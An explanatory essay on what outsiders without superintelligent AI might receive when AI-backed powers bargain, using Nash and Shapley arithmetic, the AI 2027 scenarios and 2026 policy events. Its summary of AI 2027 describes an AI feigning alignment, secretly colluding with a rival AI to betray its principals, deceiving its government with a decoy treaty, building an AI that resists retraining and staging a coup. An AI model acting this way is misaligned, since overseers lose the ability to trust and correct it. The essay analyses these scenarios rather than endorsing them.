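# What happens to people and nations with no superintelligent AI of their own when AI-backed powers bargain

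## Who would be without a superintelligent AI, and what the powers would bargain about

A superintelligent AI is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, research and negotiation. Nobody has built one as of late 2026, but several companies are openly trying. If more than one state or company succeeds, the owners may decide much of the future by agreement among themselves, with their AIs advising them or even doing the bargaining. Most people and nations would have no such AI of their own. Whether their interests would affect the outcome is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about what happens to the weak when the strong make deals.

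An *AI-backed power* is a state, company or group that controls a superintelligent AI acting on its behalf, and an *outsider* is a person, people or nation without one. In a *multipolar scenario*, several AI-backed powers coexist and none can dictate to the rest, so they have reason to bargain. If one of them instead gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, there is no bargain for outsiders to join, and the winner decides what happens to everyone else.

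Forecasters disagree about which of these is more likely, and some have changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, gave one American company a clear lead over its domestic rivals. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, looked at the state of the race in early 2026 and wrote a second story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which the leader has two strong competitors only a month behind. A month could still be a large lead, because in *AI 2027* the leading AI of early 2028 speeds up AI research two-hundredfold. At that rate, a month's lead is worth about sixteen years of unaided human work, before allowing for diminishing returns. So a close race today is weak evidence that the powers would end up evenly matched.

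*Aligned* is the term most likely to mislead. Here, an aligned AI is one that does what its principal wants, the principal being whoever the AI works for. This narrow sense doesn't cover how the AI treats third parties, although the word sounds like "good" in ordinary talk and many people hope that alignment research will produce good AIs. A perfectly aligned AI will work towards fair treatment of strangers if its principal wants that, but it will also help plan how to take their land if its principal wants the land. A human diplomat told to help take the land might balk, leak the plan or have relatives across the border. Developers could train an AI to refuse such orders no matter who gives them, but they would have to choose to do so.

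In their story, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that an aligned AI will follow human orders, "but which humans?" The fictional company's rules for its AI seem to imply a chain of command that ends with the company's leaders. Later, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials takes over the rules. Its members wonder whether they could rewrite the rules to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid answering these questions.

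### Degrees of being an outsider

The best available guide to who would lack a superintelligent AI is who lacks *frontier AI*, the most capable AI at a given time. The guide is imperfect because those without frontier AI could still develop or buy it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that companies in the United States and China build most of the top models. They surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, of the kind usually called *middle powers*, which have a substantial economy or strategic assets but no frontier AI company of their own. The survey's test was whether any developer headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada fall short on estimated computing power, even though Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada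 build general-purpose models.

Each of these places must govern models made elsewhere, by "companies it cannot license or tax", and their laws reflect that. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Middle powers are the well-off outsiders. Some people and states would have no capable AI at all, because they are too poor or because a supplier has cut them off. Many more would rent one from a foreign company. Renting would be very useful, since a superintelligent adviser could help a small country's doctors, tax office and foreign ministry. But the company decides what the AI will do and can end the service, and its home government may limit what foreigners get. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company releases a smaller superhuman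 model to the public in May 2028, secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI. A year later everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone which does its best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". Those topics probably include how to get a better deal from the AI's owner. So although a rented AI helps the renter, it does not act on the renter's behalf against its owner.

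Some people would live inside an AI-backed power whose superintelligent AI does not serve them. Many minorities and stateless peoples would be in this position, and a count of countries without a superintelligent AI would miss them. The Kurds live mainly across Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and govern none of the four. If one of those states acquired a superintelligent AI, its Kurdish citizens might gain an advocate, or the AI might make a state they already distrust far more capable. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, so they lack even a nominal claim on a government's AI. The leading democracy's AI might not serve all its citizens either. In the *AI 2027* scenario, even the richest American tycoons of 2029 rank below the "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

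### What there is to settle

Some of the agenda is familiar. Powers would bargain about borders, spheres of influence, and which weapons to build or give up. They would also bargain about economic rules, such as who may buy advanced chips and on what terms the rest of the world trades with a robot-run economy.

A newer subject for bargaining is limits on AI itself. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario of what it thinks should happen, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe and spreading its power widely. Outsiders have a large stake in such a deal, even if nobody consults them, because an AI that escaped control would affect them too.

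The powers would bargain about resources in space because nearly all the matter and energy within reach lies off the Earth, and an AI-run industry might be able to get at it within years. Nobody lives there or depends on those resources now, so the powers could easily divide them without asking anyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues include how to allocate property rights in space among the questions that need a collective decision, along with what rights digital minds should have and whether people may use AI to convert their neighbours to an ideology.

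### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the more hopeful of its two, has the most detailed published account of such a bargain, a treaty between the United States and China. By the spring of 2028, the American company OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI, Safer-4, that is aligned with its American principals. China's DeepCent-2 only pretends to be aligned. The two governments hold a summit in June. Some American delegates hear from Safer-4 through earpieces, the Chinese delegation has DeepCent-2 on its laptops, and in practice the AIs steer the talks.

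In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it does not care about China at all and will betray the Chinese population for what it does want, which is computing power, resources and endless research problems. The AIs then divide the resources of space according to their relative power, through a process similar to a game-theoretic calculation. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 may do more or less as it likes on Earth, and DeepCent-2 will accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent.

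Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce their deal. They draft a decoy treaty for the public, which sets out a generous peace between the two countries, and plan to enforce both agreements with the same mechanism. They will design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, even if it is later given other orders or retrained. They will also design chips that can run only that AI. Both countries will then replace their old chips step by step, under international monitoring, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run treaty-abiding AIs, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own AIs. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

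Third countries have no part in the bargaining. In February 2028 Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", some European leaders call for an AI effort of their own but lack the means, and the Middle East, Africa and South America look on, aware of their "growing irrelevance". The real treaty divides all of space between two parties. The rest of the world gains later, and not through the treaty. By 2029 basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, and by 2030 countries are joining a federal world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control". Outsiders end up rich by today's standards but with little say, and they owe their wealth to American generosity.

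Ordinary Chinese citizens fare better than the bargain would suggest. Although their own side's AI has traded them away, around 2030 the two AIs carry out a bloodless coup they have planned for years, and democratic elections follow. China's rulers are the clear losers. They own the data centres and believe they have a superintelligent AI, but it does not act on their behalf, so they were outsiders all along by the definition above.

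This is one team's story, and the introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes it as a forecast rather than a recommendation, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A note from November 2025 adds that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. The team also concedes that the Slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment. The good outcome for outsiders depends on luck in two other ways. DeepCent-2 happens not to want the Earth, so it gives up nothing by sparing the people there, and the Americans who control Safer-4 happen to be generous. If either were different, the same treaty would leave outsiders with very little. The split seems to be different in the AI Futures Project's second story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* A reader's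 comment on it describes caps of 25% and 50% of space resources for two AIs, with the remainder going to humans through companies that pay for it. If the comment is right, the remainder is open to outsiders with money.

### Who is in the room in late 2026

Governments are now holding talks about AI systems that are not superintelligent. Officials, not AIs, conduct these talks, and they have agreed on little so far. The terminology is confusing because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

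The United States and China had agreed by May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House named it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced a direct channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups it produced. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI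 cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The military wording is Bessent's. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi saying more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but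 offers few results* (2026). Even a firm version of the military understanding would rule out only attacks in which no human took part, so either government could still order an attack on a third country.

Other governments have noticed that they are excluded from the bargaining. In late September, around the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories' countries. The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and they want governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body, modeled on the International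 Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The United States and China did not sign. The other governments are divided, since India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign either.

The Tribune worries that a private channel for avoiding accidents could become a place where two governments write the rules for everyone else. That has not happened, and the channel as it stands may well help outsiders, who would also be hurt by an accidental war between the two. But wider forums leave many countries out too. Schwab and colleagues record that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 convention on AI. Five were from Latin America, the others were high-income countries, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined as observers in 2025, after the text was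 final. In all these settings, peoples without a state depend on some government choosing to raise their case.

An outsider's interests can enter a deal between AI-backed powers in four ways. The outsider may have something to trade or threaten with, so that the powers do better by dealing with it than by ignoring it. One or more of the powers may care what happens to it and use some of their own bargaining strength on its behalf. Someone else may speak or decide for it in the negotiations, which is called *proxy representation*. Or it may hold a *guaranteed entitlement*, a right or share that is fixed before the bargaining starts and that the powers have bound themselves to respect.

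## How a bargain is divided, and what a party outside it receives

Game theorists have two standard methods, both from the early 1950s, for calculating how self-interested parties would divide the gains from a deal. If an outsider has nothing to offer or threaten, and no friend, spokesman or prior right, both methods give it nothing. The arithmetic also shows how much a little bargaining strength would change the result, and how a deal could leave an outsider worse off.

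### Two parties

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to get when they could gain by cooperating in more than one way. His answer depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose powers A and B would get 30 each on their own and can get 100 between them by cooperating. (The units could be trillions of dollars or slices of the resources in space.) Cooperation creates an extra 40. Splitting it evenly makes the product of their gains 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 375 for a split of 25 and 15, and 300 for a split of 30 and 10. So the powers split it evenly and end with 50 each. If A were stronger, and would get 50 alone to B's 10, there would still be 40 to split, but A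 would end with 70 and B with 30.

Nash derived the rule of multiplying the parties' gains from a few assumptions. The parties won't settle for a deal if another would make both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. Nash also treated the scale on which each person measures satisfaction as arbitrary, so the rule can't depend on comparing one person's units with another's. Doubling one party's scale doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest product, but it could change which deal has the largest sum.

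In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale of value. If they could also pay each other in money, and each valued every extra dollar as much as the last, they would make equal money profits.

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also limited the paper to cases in which neither can affect the other's well-being without that person's consent. He considered only the two bargainers, which is reasonable for a trade of a whip for a pen but leaves out anyone else the deal affects.

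### Three parties, one of which adds nothing

With three or more parties, some can make a deal and leave the rest out, so the result depends on what each possible group could achieve. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to account for this in a 1953 paper, which Roth reprinted in *The Shapley Value*. He considered the parties joining the cooperation one at a time. Each party's *marginal contribution* is the amount its arrival adds to what the group can achieve. This amount usually depends on who has already joined, so a party's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of joining.

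Suppose the example also includes an outsider, C, that can achieve nothing alone. A and C together still get 30, as do B and C, and all three together get the same 100 that A and B get without C. C adds 0 in all six possible orders of joining, so its share is 0. A adds 30 when it joins before B and 70 when it joins after B. These cases are equally common, so A averages 50, and so does B.

Game theorists call a party like C a *null player*, one that adds nothing to what any coalition can achieve. One of Shapley's conditions, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, is that if nobody outside a group adds anything to any coalition, the group's members share the whole total. A and B are such a group, so they share the 100 and C gets nothing.

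Later writers usually make the zero share a separate condition, called the *null player property*. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) restate Shapley's theorem this way in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives null players nothing, and is *linear*, so that a party's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

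They also think the null player property is hard to defend ethically. It would justify giving unemployed people no share of national income, and it conflicts with John Rawls's view that the claims of the worst-off shouldn't depend on what they produce. They replace it with a weaker condition, under which a null player's share may depend on the overall total but not on how the others produce it. The rules that remain are all mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. With 30 percent of the weight on equal division, for example, C would get 10 and the powers 45 each.

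Selfish powers would not settle on such a rule. A and B can get 100 without C, so any division that gives C something, whatever the formula, leaves the two of them with less than they could have had by themselves. Somebody might impose a mixed rule on the powers, or generous powers might choose one.

### An outsider with something to add

Now suppose C can supply something useful, such as a rare mineral, that raises the three-way total to 120 but adds nothing to any smaller coalition. The table shows how much each party adds in each order of joining.

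| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 56.67 | 56.67 | 6.67 |

C gets a third of the 20 that its mineral makes possible. The other two thirds go to A and B, because the mineral is useless if either of them is missing.

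Nash's approach, extended to three parties, gives the same answer if A and B would still make their two-way deal without C. The disagreement point is then 50, 50 and 0, and the parties split the extra 20 evenly. If C could block the powers' own deal, the disagreement point would be 30, 30 and 0, the parties would have 60 to split, and C would get 20. A veto would therefore be worth more to C than the mineral, but an outsider is unlikely to have one.

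The figure of 6.67 is a reference point, not a forecast. C gains from any positive payment, and the powers gain from including C as long as they pay it less than 20. A real negotiation could end anywhere between 0 and 20, and a superintelligent negotiator facing an unaided human would presumably keep C's payment close to 0.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a short workshop paper that applies Aristotle's types of government to AI, asserts a similar view of multipolar scenarios without arguing for it. It holds that the powers compete, so they rule for their own benefit, and the interests of everyone else generally don't count. But in the example above, C gets nothing even though A and B cooperate perfectly. The paper considers successful cooperation among the powers highly improbable, and classes it as a form of rule for the common good. This doesn't follow, since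 powers can cooperate for their own good. Inoue is more persuasive about a third scenario, an "ecosystem" in which AIs, companies and individuals all depend on one another and so take one another's interests into account. Shapley's method would give such individuals a share too, because other people's gains depend on them.

### A deal that harms a bystander

An outsider can also end up worse off than if the powers had never bargained. Suppose A and B would still get 30 each without a deal, and they can choose between two deals. Deal X gives them 50 each and leaves C worse off by 40, perhaps because it lets them put their heaviest industry upwind of C. Deal Y gives them 48 each and does C no harm.

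The product of the powers' gains is 20 × 20 = 400 under X and 18 × 18 = 324 under Y, so they choose X. Neither product includes C's loss. Counting all three parties, X is worth 60 and Y is worth 96, so choosing X gains each power 2 but lowers the total by 36. A power that gave C's losses more than a twentieth of the weight it gave its own would choose Y. The Shapley value in its standard form wouldn't reflect the harm either, because it is based on what each coalition achieves for its own members.

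In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the victim of this kind of harm can pay to prevent it. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the crops are worth more than the extra cattle, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep a smaller herd, and both gain. Here, switching from X to Y costs the powers 4 in total and saves C 40, so any payment between those amounts can leave everyone better off. If C pays each power 3, the powers end with 51 each and C loses 6.

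C would probably have to pay much more than that. If all three bargain with X as the disagreement point, switching to Y creates a total gain of 36, and an even split gives each party 12. C then pays 28 to avoid losing 40, and the powers end with 62 each, well above what either deal offered. At that price, a power has a reason to draw up harmful plans it would never otherwise have considered, so that C will pay it to drop them.

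If C instead had a right not to suffer the harm, and the powers had to respect it, they would need to buy C's consent to X. That would cost them at least 40, and X is worth only 4 more to them than Y. They would choose Y, and C would pay nothing. Coase argued that when bargaining is free and reliable, the parties reach the better deal whoever holds the right, but the right determines who pays. C ends with 0 if it holds the right and about −28 if it doesn't.

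Free and reliable bargaining would be hard to achieve in C's position. C has to find out about X before the powers sign it and have a way to make an offer. In *AI 2027*, outsiders can't bid for a better treaty because the real one is secret. If C is several billion people in a hundred or more countries, they also have to agree on who pays, and each country would rather the others paid.

C also needs something to pay with that the powers want and can't simply take. Each side must also trust the other's promises. The powers must believe that C will pay, perhaps over many years, and C must believe that they won't take the payment and return to X, or come back next year with a worse deal. Two powers can hold each other to a deal because each can hurt the other, but an outsider that has just paid to avoid harm probably can't do much to a power that breaks its word.

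### When the outsider's own land is on the table

The powers may be dividing something that already belongs to C. If the extra 20 in the three-way total of 120 comes from C's land, the Shapley shares depend on what C can do with the land and whether it can keep the powers off it.

| C's control over its land | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C can hold the land and get the full 20 from it alone | 50 | 50 | 20 |
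| C can keep others off, but the land is productive only if both powers help develop it | 56.67 | 56.67 | 6.67 |
| A and B can take the land and develop it without C | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If C can hold and use the land alone, it adds 20 to any coalition it joins and gets the full 20. If it can only refuse access, the numbers are the same as in the mineral example. If A and B can take the land together, they can achieve 120 without C, so C is a null player and gets zero, even though the extra 20 came entirely from its territory. If C used to live off the land, losing that livelihood leaves it with less than zero, but the calculation leaves this out because it counts only what the coalition produces.

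So the calculation starts from who can do what to whom, and ownership counts only if it changes what the parties can do. Nash assumes that consent is required, which rules out the last row. For resources in space, which no outsider holds or can reach, the last row applies from the start.

### What superintelligence would change

Superintelligent negotiators would probably find deals that human diplomats would miss and design better ways to enforce them. How this affects C depends largely on whether C has something to offer. If it does, a power's AI would notice that C would give up to 40 to avoid deal X, and the power would have a selfish reason to tell C about the deal and ask for something in return. An AI could also negotiate with millions of outsiders at once, so lacking representation might matter less than it does now. But if C has nothing to offer, no power has a selfish reason to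 contact it. A more thorough search would also find more deals like X, which are slightly better for the powers and much worse for someone else.

Outsiders would probably come to contribute less. If AI and robots can do the work that C's people do, or find a substitute for C's mineral, the extra 20 that C adds would shrink, and C's share would fall in proportion. If the extra were 6, C would receive only 2.

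An outsider's disagreement point is a separate matter, although people often confuse the two. The examples set it at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. In reality, people the powers ignored could still farm, trade with one another and run their own factories, and they might live about as well as they do today. A country becomes poor if its neighbours outbid it for energy and food, ruin its environment or use force against it, not merely because they stop needing it. A superintelligent AI would make all three easier.

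The ability to do harm affects the bargain even if nobody uses it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier treatment of bargaining to situations involving threats. Suppose a power and C can get 100 together and would get 40 each apart, so they settle on 50 each. Now suppose the power can wreck C's economy, which would leave C with 0 and reduce the power's own payoff by 10. If C believes the power would do it, the disagreement point becomes 30 for the power and 0 for C. Splitting the remaining 70 evenly gives the power 65 and C 35, which is 15 less than C got before.

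The speed of AI bargaining would also hurt outsiders. Paying the powers to change a deal, or organising other countries against it, takes time, and outsiders mostly act through parliaments, summits and courts. Two superintelligent AIs might need only hours to settle a deal and begin carrying it out. By the time outsiders had agreed on a response, the disagreement point would have moved again.

### Whether outsiders could copy the powers

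A more hopeful view is that people can keep their share of the future without taking part in any negotiation. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers how people would fare in competition with AIs that don't share their goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

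If the assumption held for everyone, then a group with 5 percent of the world's resources could copy whatever worked for its rivals and end up with about 5 percent of the influence. Outsiders could make deals among themselves similar to those the powers made with each other. The distribution of influence would stay roughly as it was when superintelligence arrived, so it would be unequal, but most people would have some influence.

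But Christiano was writing about people who have capable AI working for them. In the discussion below the post, he describes wanting an AI that could carry out an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as well as any rival AI could. Outsiders have no superintelligent AI to do this for them. They could watch a power's AI design a new kind of factory or a financial strategy and not know how to reproduce it.

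Wei Dai, the post's most persistent critic, doubted that even people with a helpful AI could keep up. One of his objections was that humans may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to steal it. An AI that defers to what its user currently wants and understands inherits some of the user's mistakes, which other AIs can exploit. The problem is much worse for someone with no such AI, and renting one won't help them outcompete its owner.

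Even a modest difference in growth rates would greatly reduce the outsiders' share of the world's resources over time. Suppose nobody takes anything from the outsiders, who start with 10 percent of those resources and increase their holdings by 3 percent a year, while the powers increase theirs by 30 percent. (These rates are invented, but scenarios with a robot-run economy often involve faster growth than that.) After twenty years the outsiders own about 80 percent more than they did, but their share of the total has fallen from 10 percent to about a tenth of one percent. If influence depends on a party's share of resources, the outsiders then have almost no influence.

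Outsiders can copy a strategy without understanding it by owning part of whoever is using it. A pension fund in Nairobi with shares in an AI company would grow along with the company. This works only as long as the company and its government honour the shares, so the investor is relying on a guaranteed entitlement. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an AI that only looks trustworthy, and outsiders would have a hard time telling it from one that is.

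### When the powers fail to agree

The Nash solution and the Shapley value describe how selfish, rational parties would divide the gains if they reach a deal. Real governments are less selfish and less rational than this, and sometimes they reach no deal. For outsiders, that could be worse than a deal that leaves them out.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that neither alignment nor intelligence guarantees that superintelligent AIs will find a settlement both sides prefer to war. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. Torges thinks a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have done the same.

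Both sides would usually prefer many possible deals to fighting, but each side likes different ones. Two AIs may also have different standards for what makes a deal acceptable. One might want the largest total gain, while the other wants an equal division. Torges imagines a power making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, which the other power rejects as unfair, so that war follows. Rejecting the offer looks irrational at that point, but a reputation for rejecting unfair offers protects a party from exploitation. A developer might therefore build a commitment to reject them into an AI, or the AI might acquire one in training. The powers could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining, unless their weapons were so destructive that the first exchange decided the outcome.

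Differences in belief can have the same effect. One AI may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff, and there may be no neutral way to decide which initial belief was reasonable. The AIs also cannot easily agree on a bargaining method, since any method would favour one side, and choosing one is another bargaining problem. The two AIs in *AI 2027* avoid these problems because they agree from the start on a rule and on how strong each side is.

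The evidence that separately built AIs would clash in this way is indirect. Torges draws an analogy with experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 25 to 57 percent. If upbringing can change people's sense of a fair offer that much, training might do the same to AIs. But very capable AIs may well reason their way to a standard both can accept. Torges accepts that this is possible and claims only that it isn't guaranteed.

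A war between AI-backed powers would probably kill many people in countries that had no part in the quarrel. So an outsider can have good reason to want a deal that harms it. Suppose C loses 40 under deal X, as before, 200 in a war, and nothing if the powers stay at peace without a deal. C should prefer X whenever the chance of war without the deal is more than one in five.

Torges suggests that AI developers coordinate in advance, either by training their AIs to bargain in compatible ways or by building a single AI together. Compatible bargaining would make war less likely and deals like X easier to reach. A joint AI would remove the danger of war between its owners, but outsiders would then face one power instead of two and could no longer offer their mineral to a rival.

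## What outsiders can still trade or threaten

In the worked example, C got a share because the powers couldn't get its mineral anywhere else. Some real countries are in a similar position today. A Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories use them to make chips for American AI companies. The Gulf states have money and energy to spare, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons. In return, most of these countries want access to frontier AI, and during 2026 they saw how quickly Washington could take it away.

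### How foreigners lost access in 2026

In April, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), notes that the first list included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic told officials that it planned to widen access, they intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht worries that such head starts could become routine and spread from computer security to research and manufacturing, where each lead would help to build the next.

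On 12 June the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

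The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

So Washington doesn't seem to have been trying to extract anything from foreign governments. Still, a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it that evening because of a dispute it had no part in. Foreigners' one protection was accidental. Anthropic didn't try to sort its customers by nationality, so the order hurt Americans as well. A company that expects more such orders has a reason to build nationality checks, which could spare Americans next time and make the order easier for the United States to give.

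### Chips and the machines that make them

Leicht names three inputs that AI developers would struggle to do without: ASML's machines, South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and Taiwan's chips. If a supplier refuses to sell, the buyer must wait until it can make a replacement. Amadori and colleagues, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), agree that these suppliers could delay an AI programme, but expect the superpowers to develop their own supply chains in "a handful of years".

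Suppose a replacement takes five years to build. If the supplier cuts off sales before the buyer starts building, the buyer goes without for five years. If the buyer has already been building for three years, it goes without for two, and after five years the cutoff does it no harm. A supplier that keeps making threats without carrying them out may therefore only persuade its customer to start building.

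The delay could be shorter than this subtraction suggests. A refusal stops new deliveries, but the chips already in data centres keep working, and the AI that runs on them can help design the replacement. If AI doubled the speed of the last two years of work, the delay would be one year. If several suppliers refused, a buyer could work on all the replacements at once, so the delays wouldn't be added together. If the Dutch machines take five years to replace and the Korean memory takes two, the buyer waits five years, and a Korean refusal would add no delay to a Dutch one.

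The harm from a delay depends on how close the nearest rival is. If the United States were only a month ahead of China, a two-year delay would lose it the race, provided that China could keep going. With no close rival, it could wait. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage in a close race, but that is also when using it would most anger their best customer. The United States could respond with tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, and it has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts.

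### Sites and energy for data centres

American AI companies are short of places to build data centres. About three-quarters of US voters in this year's election opposed a new one in their own community, according to a poll cited in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Leicht suggests that other countries offer sites, funding, electricity or political tolerance in exchange for guaranteed use of the AI the centres run. He thinks the United States would find such a deal hard to break because breaking it would mean losing working computers it had paid for.

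The United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. In return, according to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, the country gained access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre system.

A country that hosts data centres can cut off their electricity or send in the police. If it houses 5 percent of a company's computing power, a refusal would deprive the company of roughly that share, and the share falls as the company builds elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, so a host with no quarrel of its own could become a target.

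President Trump may close this market before the hosts can use it. On 20 November 2026 he said he would not allow US companies to build data centres in other countries, then said they could if they paid "a tremendous tax". WFTV reported that he had not yet told his staff about the idea. Only Congress can impose taxes, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* notes, and the Democrats had just won both houses, so the tax may never be enacted. Ten days after Trump's remarks, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, presented partnerships abroad as the solution to the opposition at home. They may win the argument, since the US is short of sites. But a host can't count on a power to accept a deal just because it would benefit both sides.

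### Customers, money and allies

Outsiders can refuse to buy a power's AI systems. The power then loses influence, as well as revenue that its AI companies use to pay for their next generation of models. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". They can't become the default if the rest of the world buys Chinese systems.

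Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argued in a 2026 essay that countries should use frontier AI heavily, because a company then loses more by cutting them off. But a government can override the company's commercial interest, as it did with the Fable 5 order. Although Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to lose and objected publicly, it complied at once. Foreign customers would also matter less as the AI power's own economy grew. Forethought imagines the United States producing 99 percent of world output, and an economy like that would gain little from selling to the other 1 percent.

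The essay also suggests that middle powers invest billions or trillions of dollars in the leading AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. An investor has the most leverage before it pays, because afterwards it depends on the company and the company's government to honour the agreement. The host of a data centre keeps more leverage after a deal because it still has physical access to the building.

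Allies offer bases, intelligence, votes in international bodies and help in a war. Leicht thinks that some countries have enough of these to obtain a stable deal without building any data centres. Withdrawing them would hurt the United States most while it expects to fight or contain China near the allies' territory. Allies would have less leverage if new weapons made foreign bases unnecessary, or if the United States and China settled their differences, even though allies have good reason to want such a settlement.

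### Nuclear weapons

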